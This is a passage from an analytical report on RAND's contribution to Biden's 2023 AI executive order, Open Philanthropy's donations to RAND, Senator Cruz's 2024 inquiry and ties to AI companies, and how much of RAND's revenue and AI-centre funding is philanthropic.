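The spokesperson presented RAND's initial recommendations as a modest contribution, presumably because officials could accept or reject them. The researcher thought RAND had influence because its recommendations came first. The researcher has a point, since people who edit a draft often keep its structure and many of its numbers. But officials were free to change what RAND gave them, and advising governments has been RAND's business since the 1940s.

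In an ordinary study for the Air Force, the government chooses the question and pays for the research. If RAND proposed provisions before officials had decided what the order should contain, it was helping to set the government's agenda, and who paid for its staff's time matters more. None of the published accounts shows whether a federal sponsor, Open Philanthropy or RAND itself paid for the work on the order.

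RAND researcher Sella Nevo responded to the Politico article under his own name. He directed RAND's Meselson Center, a small new unit that worked on biological threats and emerging technology and whose funding included gifts from Open Philanthropy. In December 2023, he told VentureBeat that neither he nor the center had been directly involved in the executive order or had known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced its non-security parts. He found the article "conspiratorial" in tone and said of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do." His denial covers only his own center and does not establish what Alstott and his colleagues did.

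### The staff meeting

Politico also reported unease within RAND, including at an internal meeting in late 2023. Some employees worried about RAND's objectivity because of the new funder and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing catastrophes from AI and pandemics. An employee who doubted that priority could reasonably worry that RAND was taking sides in an unsettled argument.

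The second-hand accounts of the meeting by Cruz, VentureBeat and DailyAI don't describe the exchange, give the number of employees who objected, reproduce any recording or report how Matheny answered. His acknowledgment of RAND's help with the order dates from the same period, but Cruz doesn't say where he made it. RAND has about 2,000 staff, and from these accounts the complaint could have come from one person or a large group.

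The evidence for the main claims about RAND and its staff varies a good deal:

| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Alstott publicly recommended measures like those in the order | The published testimony and order |
| RAND shares its research and expertise with policymakers | Jeffrey Hiday, RAND spokesperson, by name |
| The Meselson Center had no direct part in the order | Sella Nevo, its director, by name |
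| Matheny said before the signing that RAND had helped | Cruz, citing Politico |
| RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts | Cruz, citing Politico, with no source named |
| RAND had become an "influence operation" | One anonymous AI researcher |
| Employees worried about RAND's objectivity | Politico's report; later accounts name no employee |

Hiday and Nevo both defended advising governments. The employees reportedly worried about who pays for the advice and what the funder believes, and neither man addressed that directly in his quoted remarks.

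In January 2024 Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that effective altruism and its opposite, a movement for faster technological progress, were not "particularly helpful." He described both as a small group's assumptions about the world. But he also defended RAND, saying that its strength was its diversity of thought and inviting anyone to try to push an ideological agenda there, "because it is not set up to do that."

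In later statements, RAND staff disagreed about AI. In a March 2024 newsletter, RAND asked its researchers what they saw as the biggest risk. Benjamin Boudreaux described harms that build up slowly, like climate change, and Jonathan Welburn was most concerned about inequality. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist wrote that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns than "AI doom."

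These opinions make it harder to argue that RAND required its staff to share the funder's outlook. They are weak evidence about the complaint at the meeting, because none of these researchers was discussing Open Philanthropy's money, and RAND chose whom to feature in its newsletter. No survey of RAND staff on the gifts appears to be public, and no current employee appears to have criticized the gifts by name. The lack of public criticism is hard to interpret, since an employee who objected publicly would be criticizing the president's fundraising.

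### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz went further than Politico on one point, writing that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. Alstott (2023) gave that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, to a homeland security subcommittee on September 19, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could assist with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He wanted the government to oversee the computing hardware, training and release of powerful models, and the sale of synthetic DNA.

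The table compares his six recommendations with section 4 of the order. A close match means the order placed substantially the same duty on the same people.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require owners of large clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, to report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Required reports on clusters, at a higher threshold; planned reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers only; set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
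| 2. Require developers of frontier models, for example those trained with over 10^26 operations, to guard against theft and leaks | Used the same number as an interim threshold; required developers to report their protections but set no minimum | Partial |
| 3. Subject these models to independent assessment before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own red-team results; provided no independent assessment and no power to delay a release | Partial |
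| 4. Create a legal safe harbor in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Contained no such provision in section 4 | None |
| 5. Require sellers of DNA synthesis services and devices to check who their customers are | Encouraged customer screening; told research agencies to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow the framework | Partial |
| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease | Covered the screening of sequences in the same framework, without a length threshold or a duty on every seller | Partial |

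Cruz's claim is therefore wrong about the fourth recommendation and exaggerated about the other five, which the order addressed, usually in a weaker form. Some parts match closely, notably the duty to report clusters and the figure of 10^26. The cluster thresholds differ more than their wording suggests, because the order's is about ten times Alstott's example. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in training, so the order's threshold corresponds to about 100,000 such chips.

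Biden's order differs most from the third recommendation. Alstott compared the assessment he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which ends in a decision about whether the rocket may fly. The order asked companies for test results but gave officials no such decision to make. This difference may reflect the limits on what a president can do without Congress more than any disagreement with RAND.

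### Whether the donor caused the match

The overlap is good evidence that RAND's ideas influenced the order, especially alongside the reports of written drafts. But the two texts can't establish whether RAND's recommendations came before the White House's decisions. If Alstott was already helping the White House by September, he may have been publicly recommending measures that officials had already privately chosen.

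Comparing the testimony with the order can't show that Open Philanthropy's funding caused the overlap. That would require evidence that, without the money, Alstott or his colleagues would have recommended something else, or would have lacked the time or position to recommend anything.

Matheny and Alstott had worked on these subjects before the gifts. In 2007, Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies, and the two men had worked together in the White House before joining RAND in 2022. Those jobs could explain their views and their access to the people drafting the order.

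Matheny's public warnings also began before the first published gift to RAND, in April 2023. On March 8, he told senators that AI was advancing faster than the government could adapt (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). On April 19, he told the Senate that he feared new cyberweapons and bioweapons made with models that were stolen or built with American technology (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Given this timing, the gifts are unlikely to have created these opinions, but they could still have paid for more people to develop them into policy.

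Several of the provisions also had other origins. The rules on cloud customers extended Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on January 19, 2021, as Biden explained in a message printed by the U.S. House of Representatives. Nevo pointed out that AI companies had already promised to secure their model weights in voluntary commitments to the White House, months before his team's report. The order directed officials to build the framework for DNA screening on existing government guidance where appropriate. The third and fourth recommendations have no such clear precedent in these documents, and the order followed those two least.

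This weakens the case against RAND, but it doesn't rule out a wider effect of the donor's money. The hearing record of the U.S. Senate (2023) lists two witnesses besides Alstott: Gregory Allen, who ran an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET. Good Ventures had by then funded work at all three witnesses' institutions. Senators who wanted a second opinion on Alstott's proposals therefore heard it from witnesses at two more organizations with ties to the same donor, though that doesn't mean the three men agreed or that the money affected their testimony.

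### The press debate on effective altruism

The order set off a wider argument about effective altruists in Washington. The day before Politico's article came out, VentureBeat published a report on why AI companies and RAND wanted to protect model weights. Its reporter then learned that Open Philanthropy had helped fund RAND's study of the subject, and that all five authors, including Matheny and Alstott, had strong connections to effective altruism. The reporter wrote a second article to add this context.

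Nevo replied that these connections were hardly surprising, since effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, and anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. This is a fair explanation of how RAND could hire so many people from one movement without intending to. It also shows how a donor's influence could work through hiring.

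Some critics had interests of their own. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that language models posed no existential threat and that his company protected its weights for business reasons. Cohere competes with Anthropic, which has many ties to effective altruism, and stricter rules could have raised Cohere's costs. A biosecurity researcher who called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration" spoke to Politico anonymously.

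Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, denied that effective altruists had duped officials. He said that many people responsible for American security had worked on AI long before the movement arrived in Washington. His company, Gladstone AI, tested AI systems and took no philanthropic money, though it sold its services to governments worried about AI. Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, did not think the push to secure model weights was purely a cynical business calculation. But he saw a problem with the movement's priorities, because every other risk looks small to people who treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility.

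The argument continued in 2026. In April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't prove donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. It added that some critics say this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates.

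## The Senate inquiry and RAND's ties to AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Nine months after Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's order, Cruz demanded documents about RAND's role. In his September 13, 2024, letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he wrote that RAND was involved because it had ties to AI companies that stood to gain from the order and because it had already helped the Biden administration censor Americans on social media. The first accusation concerns Open Philanthropy's gifts and the people around them, and the second federal contracts.

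### The document requests

Cruz gave RAND two weeks, until September 27, and invited anyone with inside knowledge to write to a whistleblower address at the committee. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five requests. He wanted RAND to:

- explain its role in drafting the order;
- name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, who had come from the federal government since the signing, or who had received pay for their RAND work from another organization since January 20, 2021;
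- identify its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since that date;
- list its meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023;
- hand over all documents and research it had given the federal government since January 20, 2021.

The last request covers most of RAND's work, including secret work. Cruz did not ask for RAND's agreements with Open Philanthropy, its correspondence with the funder's staff or an account of how Matheny had spent the gifts. Only the question about outside pay touches on donors, so the committee would have learned very little about the funder from a full reply, though a lot about RAND's dealings with the White House.

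RAND does not appear to have replied publicly, though it may have answered privately. No hearing, subpoena or committee report on RAND seems to have come from the letter. Cruz led the committee's minority at the time and could not force RAND to answer. He was much better placed to do so once he became chairman in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order that month and the inquiry lost its main subject.

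Cruz made similar accusations against others. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes his inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, which he accused of hiding its support for Biden's AI agenda. He also asked the Justice Department about European involvement in American AI rules, in a letter the committee announced in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

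### The censorship claims

Cruz cites a list of research projects as evidence that RAND took part in censorship. In September 2021 the Department of Homeland Security hired RAND to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information. In June 2022 it gave RAND a contract, without competition, to develop a research agenda on countering false information. A 2023 report from the RAND division that runs the department's research center discussed tracking false claims in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). In April 2024 two RAND researchers suggested that Congress consider basic content moderation requirements for AI platforms, or make developers liable for what their systems produce.

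A senator who sees such rules as a threat to free speech has a real disagreement with the April 2024 paper. But none of these projects shows RAND removing a post or asking a platform to remove one. Cruz came closest to alleging this when he wrote that watchdog groups were worried that awards "like these" had led to censorship. He traced only federal money in this part of the letter, so even if he were right, the fault would lie with RAND's work for a government sponsor, not with its private donors.

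### The funding claims

Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in the previous year for work on the risks of advanced AI. That amount is the correct sum of two gifts, $5.5 million dated April 2023 and $10.5 million dated October 2023, but it was out of date. Three more gifts had brought the published AI total to $29.5 million by August 2024. Cruz also left out the biosecurity money.

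His description of the purpose is less accurate. The phrase he quoted about AI risk is the name of one of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking areas. Matheny had put part of the larger gift into a China center and RAND's graduate school.

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Open Philanthropy began as a way for Good Ventures to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and was funding AI safety before either company existed. Open Philanthropy was also a donor to OpenAI, giving it $30 million in 2017, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Moskovitz, his wife and their foundation owned no part of OpenAI.

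Open Philanthropy did have close ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Cruz could have accurately described Open Philanthropy as a funder with close personal and financial links to AI companies without weakening his argument much.

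He also claimed that the order protected established AI companies. But its reporting duties applied only to developers of the largest models, in practice Anthropic, OpenAI and a few competitors, so it was a poor way to shield them from new rivals. It is more plausible that fear of dangerous models could lead to stricter rules later, such as the independent assessments Alstott wanted, and that rich companies could afford these more easily.

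### From Moskovitz to RAND

The financial case against RAND depends on its indirect connection to Anthropic through Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Each of these ties exists, but together they prove less than critics suggest.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The Washington Examiner called him a major investor in that round, and Forbes valued his stake at about $500 million in 2025. So for several years he stood to gain personally if Anthropic did well, and government AI policy could affect how well it did.

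Moskovitz and Tuna also finance Open Philanthropy, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). This gives the couple great power over Open Philanthropy's priorities. But their fortune came mainly from Facebook, and their funding of Open Philanthropy does not show that Anthropic's money reached RAND. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff, so the couple rely on Open Philanthropy's staff to find and recommend grants.

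Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, at least $59.4 million from 2023 to September 2025, are the best documented link. They gave RAND a reason to want the funder's approval, but they do not show that the funder sought any benefit for Anthropic.

The whole chain would amount to corruption only if Moskovitz supported RAND partly in the hope that its work would make Anthropic more valuable. This is financially possible, since the gifts to RAND come to about 12% of the Anthropic stake's estimated value in 2025, and a modest rise in the share price could have repaid them. But Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and they were funding AI safety research years before Anthropic existed. No document that Cruz or the *Examiner* cited shows Moskovitz, or anyone acting for him, asking RAND to help the company.

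### The transfer of the Anthropic stake

In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Coacci (2025) also reported the transfer in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*.

The transfer weakens the claim that Moskovitz could grow richer through RAND's work. But he still held the stake personally before 2025, and about 80% of the money in Open Philanthropy's published gifts to RAND dates from that period.

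The couple also have a different interest in Anthropic's share price. If it rises, their charities have more to give away, and the couple presumably still have a large say in where the money goes. A funder that expects to spend this money on AI safety may sincerely want Anthropic to be careful and successful. RAND research that favored strict limits on all the leading companies, including Anthropic, could therefore reduce the funder's future budget.

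### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

Cruz told Matheny that he was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left the trust about nine months earlier.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the first trustees. The Trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and its share of the board grows over time to a majority. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain major decisions. The arrangements are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

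Anthropic later disclosed that Matheny had stepped down from its Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. The notice appears in the discussion under the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Matheny left before the Trust's first announced board appointment, in May 2024.

Cruz's mistake was common. He cited Anthropic's announcement of the first trustees, which does not mention Matheny's departure. Even Stein-Perlman, who followed the Trust closely, at first inferred from a press article that Matheny was still a member. *Anthropic* (Pasricha, 2025), a chart of the company's leadership, still listed him in November 2025.

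An accurate account would have been more awkward for RAND. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order that RAND staff had helped draft. The order imposed duties on companies like Anthropic. Matheny's reason for leaving shows that he or the company saw a possible conflict with RAND's policy work, but he left only after Biden had signed the order. He resigned in the same month that Politico published its article, but Anthropic did not give the day, so it is impossible to tell which came first.

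### Muehlhauser, McCauley and the Horizon fellows

Luke Muehlhauser's overlapping roles matter more to the gifts. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and also sat on Anthropic's board. He recommended both of the 2023 gifts that Cruz counted, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* names him as the officer behind the $2.5 million gift of April 2024, when he was still on Anthropic's board. He left the board in May 2024 to concentrate on Open Philanthropy, according to a company announcement that Stein-Perlman reproduced.

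This link is more direct than the one through Moskovitz, because Muehlhauser took part in choosing RAND. As a director, he had a legal duty to Anthropic, which had a clear interest in the policies RAND was studying. The discretionary terms gave him no formal say over RAND's reports, and the gifts did not depend on his board seat, since he kept recommending money for RAND after he left the board. Still, readers of RAND's work on AI regulation had good reason to want to know about the link.

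Tasha McCauley's post is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence at RAND. Cruz described her as an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND and an advocate of effective altruism who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. She left after the board tried and failed to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2024 she and another former director, Helen Toner, argued publicly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, so she is unlikely to have promoted OpenAI's interests at RAND. Her post better supports the complaint that RAND was hiring from one intellectual circle, because she shared the funder's concern about AI.

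Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND and also helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship organization that placed fellows at RAND. Matheny, RAND's president, sat on Horizon's board when Cruz wrote. To the extent that Horizon paid these fellows, RAND gained staff time that does not appear in the totals of Open Philanthropy's gifts. Cruz did not say how many fellows were at RAND or name a report that any of them had worked on.

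Several of the ties were in place when Biden signed the order but had ended by the time Cruz complained about them:

| Tie | October 30, 2023 | September 13, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz personally held a stake in Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board | Yes | No |
| Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust | Yes | No |
| McCauley sat on OpenAI's board | Yes | No |
| Matheny sat on Horizon's board | Not established | Yes |

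### The criticism from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described effective altruists taking senior posts at RAND and repeated some employees' complaint about an agenda. It relied on much the same events as Politico.

In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a speech that Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017, while he worked at IARPA. He said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended working from outside government, in think tanks and at specialized government contractors, both of which describe RAND.

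An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since carried out this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. A RAND spokesperson answered that Matheny believed sound policy analysis requires a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The speech went further than encouraging public service, because Matheny urged members of one movement to seek influence. It is good evidence of what he hoped to achieve through hiring, but he gave it five years before he joined RAND, and it is not evidence of what his staff later concluded.

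The spokesperson also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the executive order and that RAND's researchers had provided expertise "in response to requests from policymakers." This is consistent with Matheny's earlier acknowledgment that RAND had helped. It also answers the charge that RAND pushed its ideas on the White House, although officials who ask for advice can still end up adopting the adviser's agenda.

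The spokesperson denied that RAND approached AI in general through the "lens" of an existential threat. As proof that RAND was still warning about AI, Fox cited posts about the economics of cybersecurity and about people using chatbots for mental health support. These examples fit the denial, since neither concerns an existential threat. The spokesperson added that much of RAND's analysis dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centers, energy and the evaluation of AI systems, and that Matheny wanted to help the administration shape its policies.

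Two months later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the wider network of donors. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Open Philanthropy had spent more than $580 million on research on catastrophic AI risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had openly credited its grantees with influencing policy, writing in 2024 that without its AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act."

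In April 2026, the *Washington Examiner* reported that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan at the White House, before Matheny joined RAND. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. The newspaper pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time the two men entered government. It also noted that Buchanan had helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic in 2025 urged the Trump administration to keep.

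Anthropic's later support is weak evidence that anyone adopted the controls to benefit the company, since many people with no stake in it also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Buchanan denied any impropriety and said both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* asked RAND for comment from Matheny but printed no reply.

The newspaper cautioned that donors often back people who already agree with them. That caution also applies to RAND, since Matheny held his views on AI before the gifts began.

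Coefficient Giving's ties to AI companies may grow stronger. In September 2026 Smith reported that it was a favorite of Anthropic's executives and likely to become one of the main channels for donations from people enriched by the company's planned stock market listing. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The Next Web argued that money for independent scrutiny of AI would increasingly come from shares in the companies under scrutiny, and would shrink if those shares fell. None of these reports traces such money to RAND. If Anthropic's staff do give through Coefficient on a large scale, Cruz's phrase about a charitable arm will be more accurate than when he wrote it.

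## How much of RAND's income is philanthropic by 2025

A donor's leverage over RAND depends partly on how much RAND would lose if the donor stopped giving, which was little before 2023. In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, contributions and foundation grants made up about 19% of RAND's revenue, roughly twice their share three years earlier. The share is almost certainly higher in the units that study frontier AI, although RAND's accounts don't show their budgets separately.

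### Revenue by source

RAND's *How We're Funded* breaks down $469.7 million of revenue for fiscal 2025. The table compares this breakdown with the one for fiscal 2022, which InfluenceWatch copied from an earlier version of the page.

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2022 ($m) | Fiscal 2025 ($m) | Change ($m) | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary's office and other national security agencies | 62.1 | 82.1 | +20.0 | 17.5% |
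| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 55.7 | 72.6 | +16.9 | 15.5% |
| Homeland Security | 54.3 | 58.3 | +4.0 | 12.4% |
| Air Force | 47.4 | 55.7 | +8.3 | 11.9% |
| Army | 41.8 | 47.1 | +5.3 | 10.0% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 18.4 | +6.8 | 3.9% |
| **All federal sources** | **272.9** | **334.2** | **+61.3** | **71.2%** |
| Contributions | 14.2 | 59.2 | +45.0 | 12.6% |
| Foundations | 18.4 | 32.2 | +13.8 | 6.9% |
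| **Contributions and foundations** | **32.6** | **91.4** | **+58.8** | **19.5%** |
| All other sources | 50.7 | 44.1 | −6.6 | 9.4% |
| **Total** | **356.2** | **469.7** | **+113.5** | **100%** |

Federal agencies still supplied 71% of RAND's income, and every federal category grew. But contributions and foundation grants together grew by nearly as many dollars as federal funding did, though they started at less than an eighth of its size. Contributions alone more than quadrupled to $59.2 million, exceeding the $55.7 million from the Air Force, RAND's first sponsor. This comparison somewhat overstates donors' power, because the Air Force is a single client and the contributions came from dozens of people and institutions.

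RAND's long fundraising campaign raised more than $466 million, which paid for work on democracy, education and justice policy as well as AI (RAND, 2024). During the campaign, RAND set up 18 centers, institutes and endowed chairs, along with a research division, Global and Emerging Risks, which houses its AI centers.

### Promises counted as income

RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* report $96.7 million in contributions for fiscal 2025, up from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024. The 2025 figure is $37.5 million more than the contributions listed on RAND's website.

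Most of the difference probably comes from timing. Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit records an unconditional pledge as revenue in the year it receives the pledge, even if the donor pays over several years. A $15 million pledge paid in three yearly installments therefore adds nearly $15 million to the first year's contributions and nothing to the next two.

The accounts also show how much gift money became usable each year. In fiscal 2025 RAND received $24.7 million in gifts without donor restrictions. It also released $44.9 million of restricted gifts, meaning that a waiting period had ended or RAND had used the money for its stated purpose. The total is $69.6 million, still $10.4 million more than the website's figure.

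RAND's website gives its revenue "net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research," so it leaves out money passed on to other organizations and research that RAND starts with its own funds. That research may explain the remaining $10.4 million, since RAND pays for some of it with gifts. But RAND doesn't publish enough to fully reconcile the two figures, because its accounts don't give the cost of this research and they combine subcontracts with professional services in one $60.8 million item.

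RAND's web page now covers only fiscal 2025, so the accounts are also the better source for the years in between. The table combines these accounts with the earlier edition of RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which covers fiscal 2022 and 2023. The percentages exclude investment returns.

| Fiscal year | New contributions, including promises ($m) | Share of revenue | Gifts that became usable ($m) | Promises outstanding at year-end ($m) |
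|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14.8 | 3.7% | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| 2023 | 74.6 | 15.8% | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| 2024 | 32.7 | 7.1% | 33.4 | 26.3 |
| 2025 | 96.7 | 18.4% | 69.6 | 49.5 |

These percentages exclude research grants from private foundations, which the accounts group with government contracts. Philanthropy's full share was therefore higher in every year.

Contributions to RAND first jumped in fiscal 2023, to $74.6 million, and grants from Good Ventures could explain most of the increase. Good Ventures had paid or approved $50.5 million for RAND by June 2023, about two thirds of that year's contributions if RAND recorded the full amount that year. Contributions then fell by more than half in fiscal 2024, partly because RAND had already counted the later installments.

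Open Philanthropy's published gifts account for much less of the second jump. Open Philanthropy dated only $12.5 million of gifts to fiscal 2025, and some of that may have been installments on earlier pledges. RAND's likely share of the money the Audacious Project raised for Canary, about $21 million, could also fall in that year. Even if both sums count in full, about $63 million came from gifts whose amounts are not public.

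### The largest donor and the purposes of the gifts

At the end of September 2025, donors had promised RAND $51.3 million that they had not yet paid, before a small deduction for delay and possible default. One donor, whom RAND's accounts do not name, accounted for about 68% of this, or roughly $35 million. A year earlier, the equivalent total was $28.1 million, and the two largest donors together accounted for about 57% of it, or $16 million. The largest donor in 2025 must therefore have promised at least $19 million of new money during the year.

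The accounts also group restricted gifts by purpose. They include promised money, and they class even a gift for general support as restricted until the payment falls due. These are the balances at the end of each fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support | 8.6 | 30.2 | 18.4 | 42.2 |
| Global and Emerging Risks | 0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
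| National security research and training | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Graduate school | 18.5 | 26.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Health | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Education | 2.0 | less than 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| All purposes, including others not listed here | 65.7 | 99.6 | 114.8 | 153.9 |

General support and Global and Emerging Risks account for 86% of the growth in fiscal 2025. The balances for health and education, two of RAND's main domestic subjects, were small and shrank. Federal agencies and foundations pay for most of RAND's work on these subjects through contracts and grants, so the smaller balances don't mean that RAND did less of it.

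Unless the largest donor split its pledge among several purposes, most of it was probably for general support, which RAND's management can allocate as it chooses. Only the general support and graduate school funds were large enough to hold the whole pledge, and the graduate school fund's balance fell slightly during the year.

The $18.6 million for Global and Emerging Risks is a poor measure of donors' support for AI research. Good Ventures records its grants to RAND as general support, which can pay for AI research without entering the division's own fund.

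The division of gifts by purpose is also less reliable than the totals. While preparing its 2025 accounts, RAND found that in earlier years it had wrongly treated some gifts as restricted to a purpose and had kept others restricted after their waiting periods ended. Correcting these errors and a related one in grant revenue moved $9.3 million of its 2024 net assets out of the restricted category. In RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report*, the auditor reported a material weakness in financial controls, meaning a reasonable chance that the controls would miss a significant error. The auditor still approved the accounts, and the corrections did not change RAND's total net assets.

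### How much the AI centers depend on gifts

RAND as a whole could survive the loss of any one donor. It had a $75 million line of credit and $209.8 million in investments that its board had set aside and could spend if necessary. The largest donor's $35 million would cover about 6% of RAND's annual expenses, even if RAND received it all in one year. A research center that pays most of its staff from gifts would be much more vulnerable to losing a donor.

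The AI centers have no published budget, so this report estimates their dependence on philanthropy from the gifts. The estimate below covers the two centers and Canary together, at roughly their level in 2025 and 2026.

The lower estimate counts only gifts with a stated AI purpose. These provide about $10 million a year if the Technology and Security Policy Center spends its $6 million gift over two years and RAND spends its roughly $21 million of Audacious Project money for Canary over three.

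The higher estimate adds the rest of the discretionary gifts that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk. With the $6 million for the center, these come to $32 million over the two and a half years from April 2023, or $12.8 million a year. The estimate also assumes Open Philanthropy's $10 million for Canary was additional to the Audacious Project money, which brings Canary to $10.3 million a year. The total is about $23 million a year. This overstates how much of the published gifts went to AI, because RAND spent some of the discretionary money on its graduate school and China center. But it also leaves out biosecurity money spent on AI-related risks and any unpublished gifts, so the true figure could be higher.

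Contracts are harder to estimate. RAND's funders in fiscal 2025 included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the British science and technology department, but RAND doesn't publish how much they paid or for what. The Commerce Department, which runs the US government's main center for testing AI models, was not paying RAND to test AI that year. All of the $1.7 million that RAND spent from Commerce awards came through programs of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and was mostly for climate research.

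We assume that the AI centers earn $5 million to $20 million a year from contracts, or 1.5% to 6% of RAND's federal revenue. Better information could easily change this range.

| Yearly gifts to frontier AI work | With $5m of contracts | With $20m of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 67% from gifts | 33% from gifts |
| $23m | 82% from gifts | 53% from gifts |

On these assumptions, gifts pay for between a third and four fifths of RAND's frontier AI work, with a reasonable central estimate of somewhat more than half. The AI centers would need about $41 million a year of other income to bring that share down to RAND's overall 19% if the lower gift figure is right, or $95 million if the higher one is. The second sum is more than RAND's largest revenue line, which covers the defense secretary's office and the other national security agencies. The exact share is uncertain, but the AI centers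 almost certainly depend on donors more than the rest of RAND does.

These gifts support a fairly small group. RAND's expenses in fiscal 2025 were at least $310,000 per employee, including overhead and subcontractors, so $10 million to $23 million a year would pay for roughly 30 to 75 people. The $18.6 million balance for Global and Emerging Risks would cover the same work for ten months to almost two years, if RAND spent all of it on AI and donors paid what they had promised. If a donor left, the centers would have some time to find other money, but probably not enough to replace the gift with government contracts on the same scale.

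### Federal cuts and RAND's layoffs

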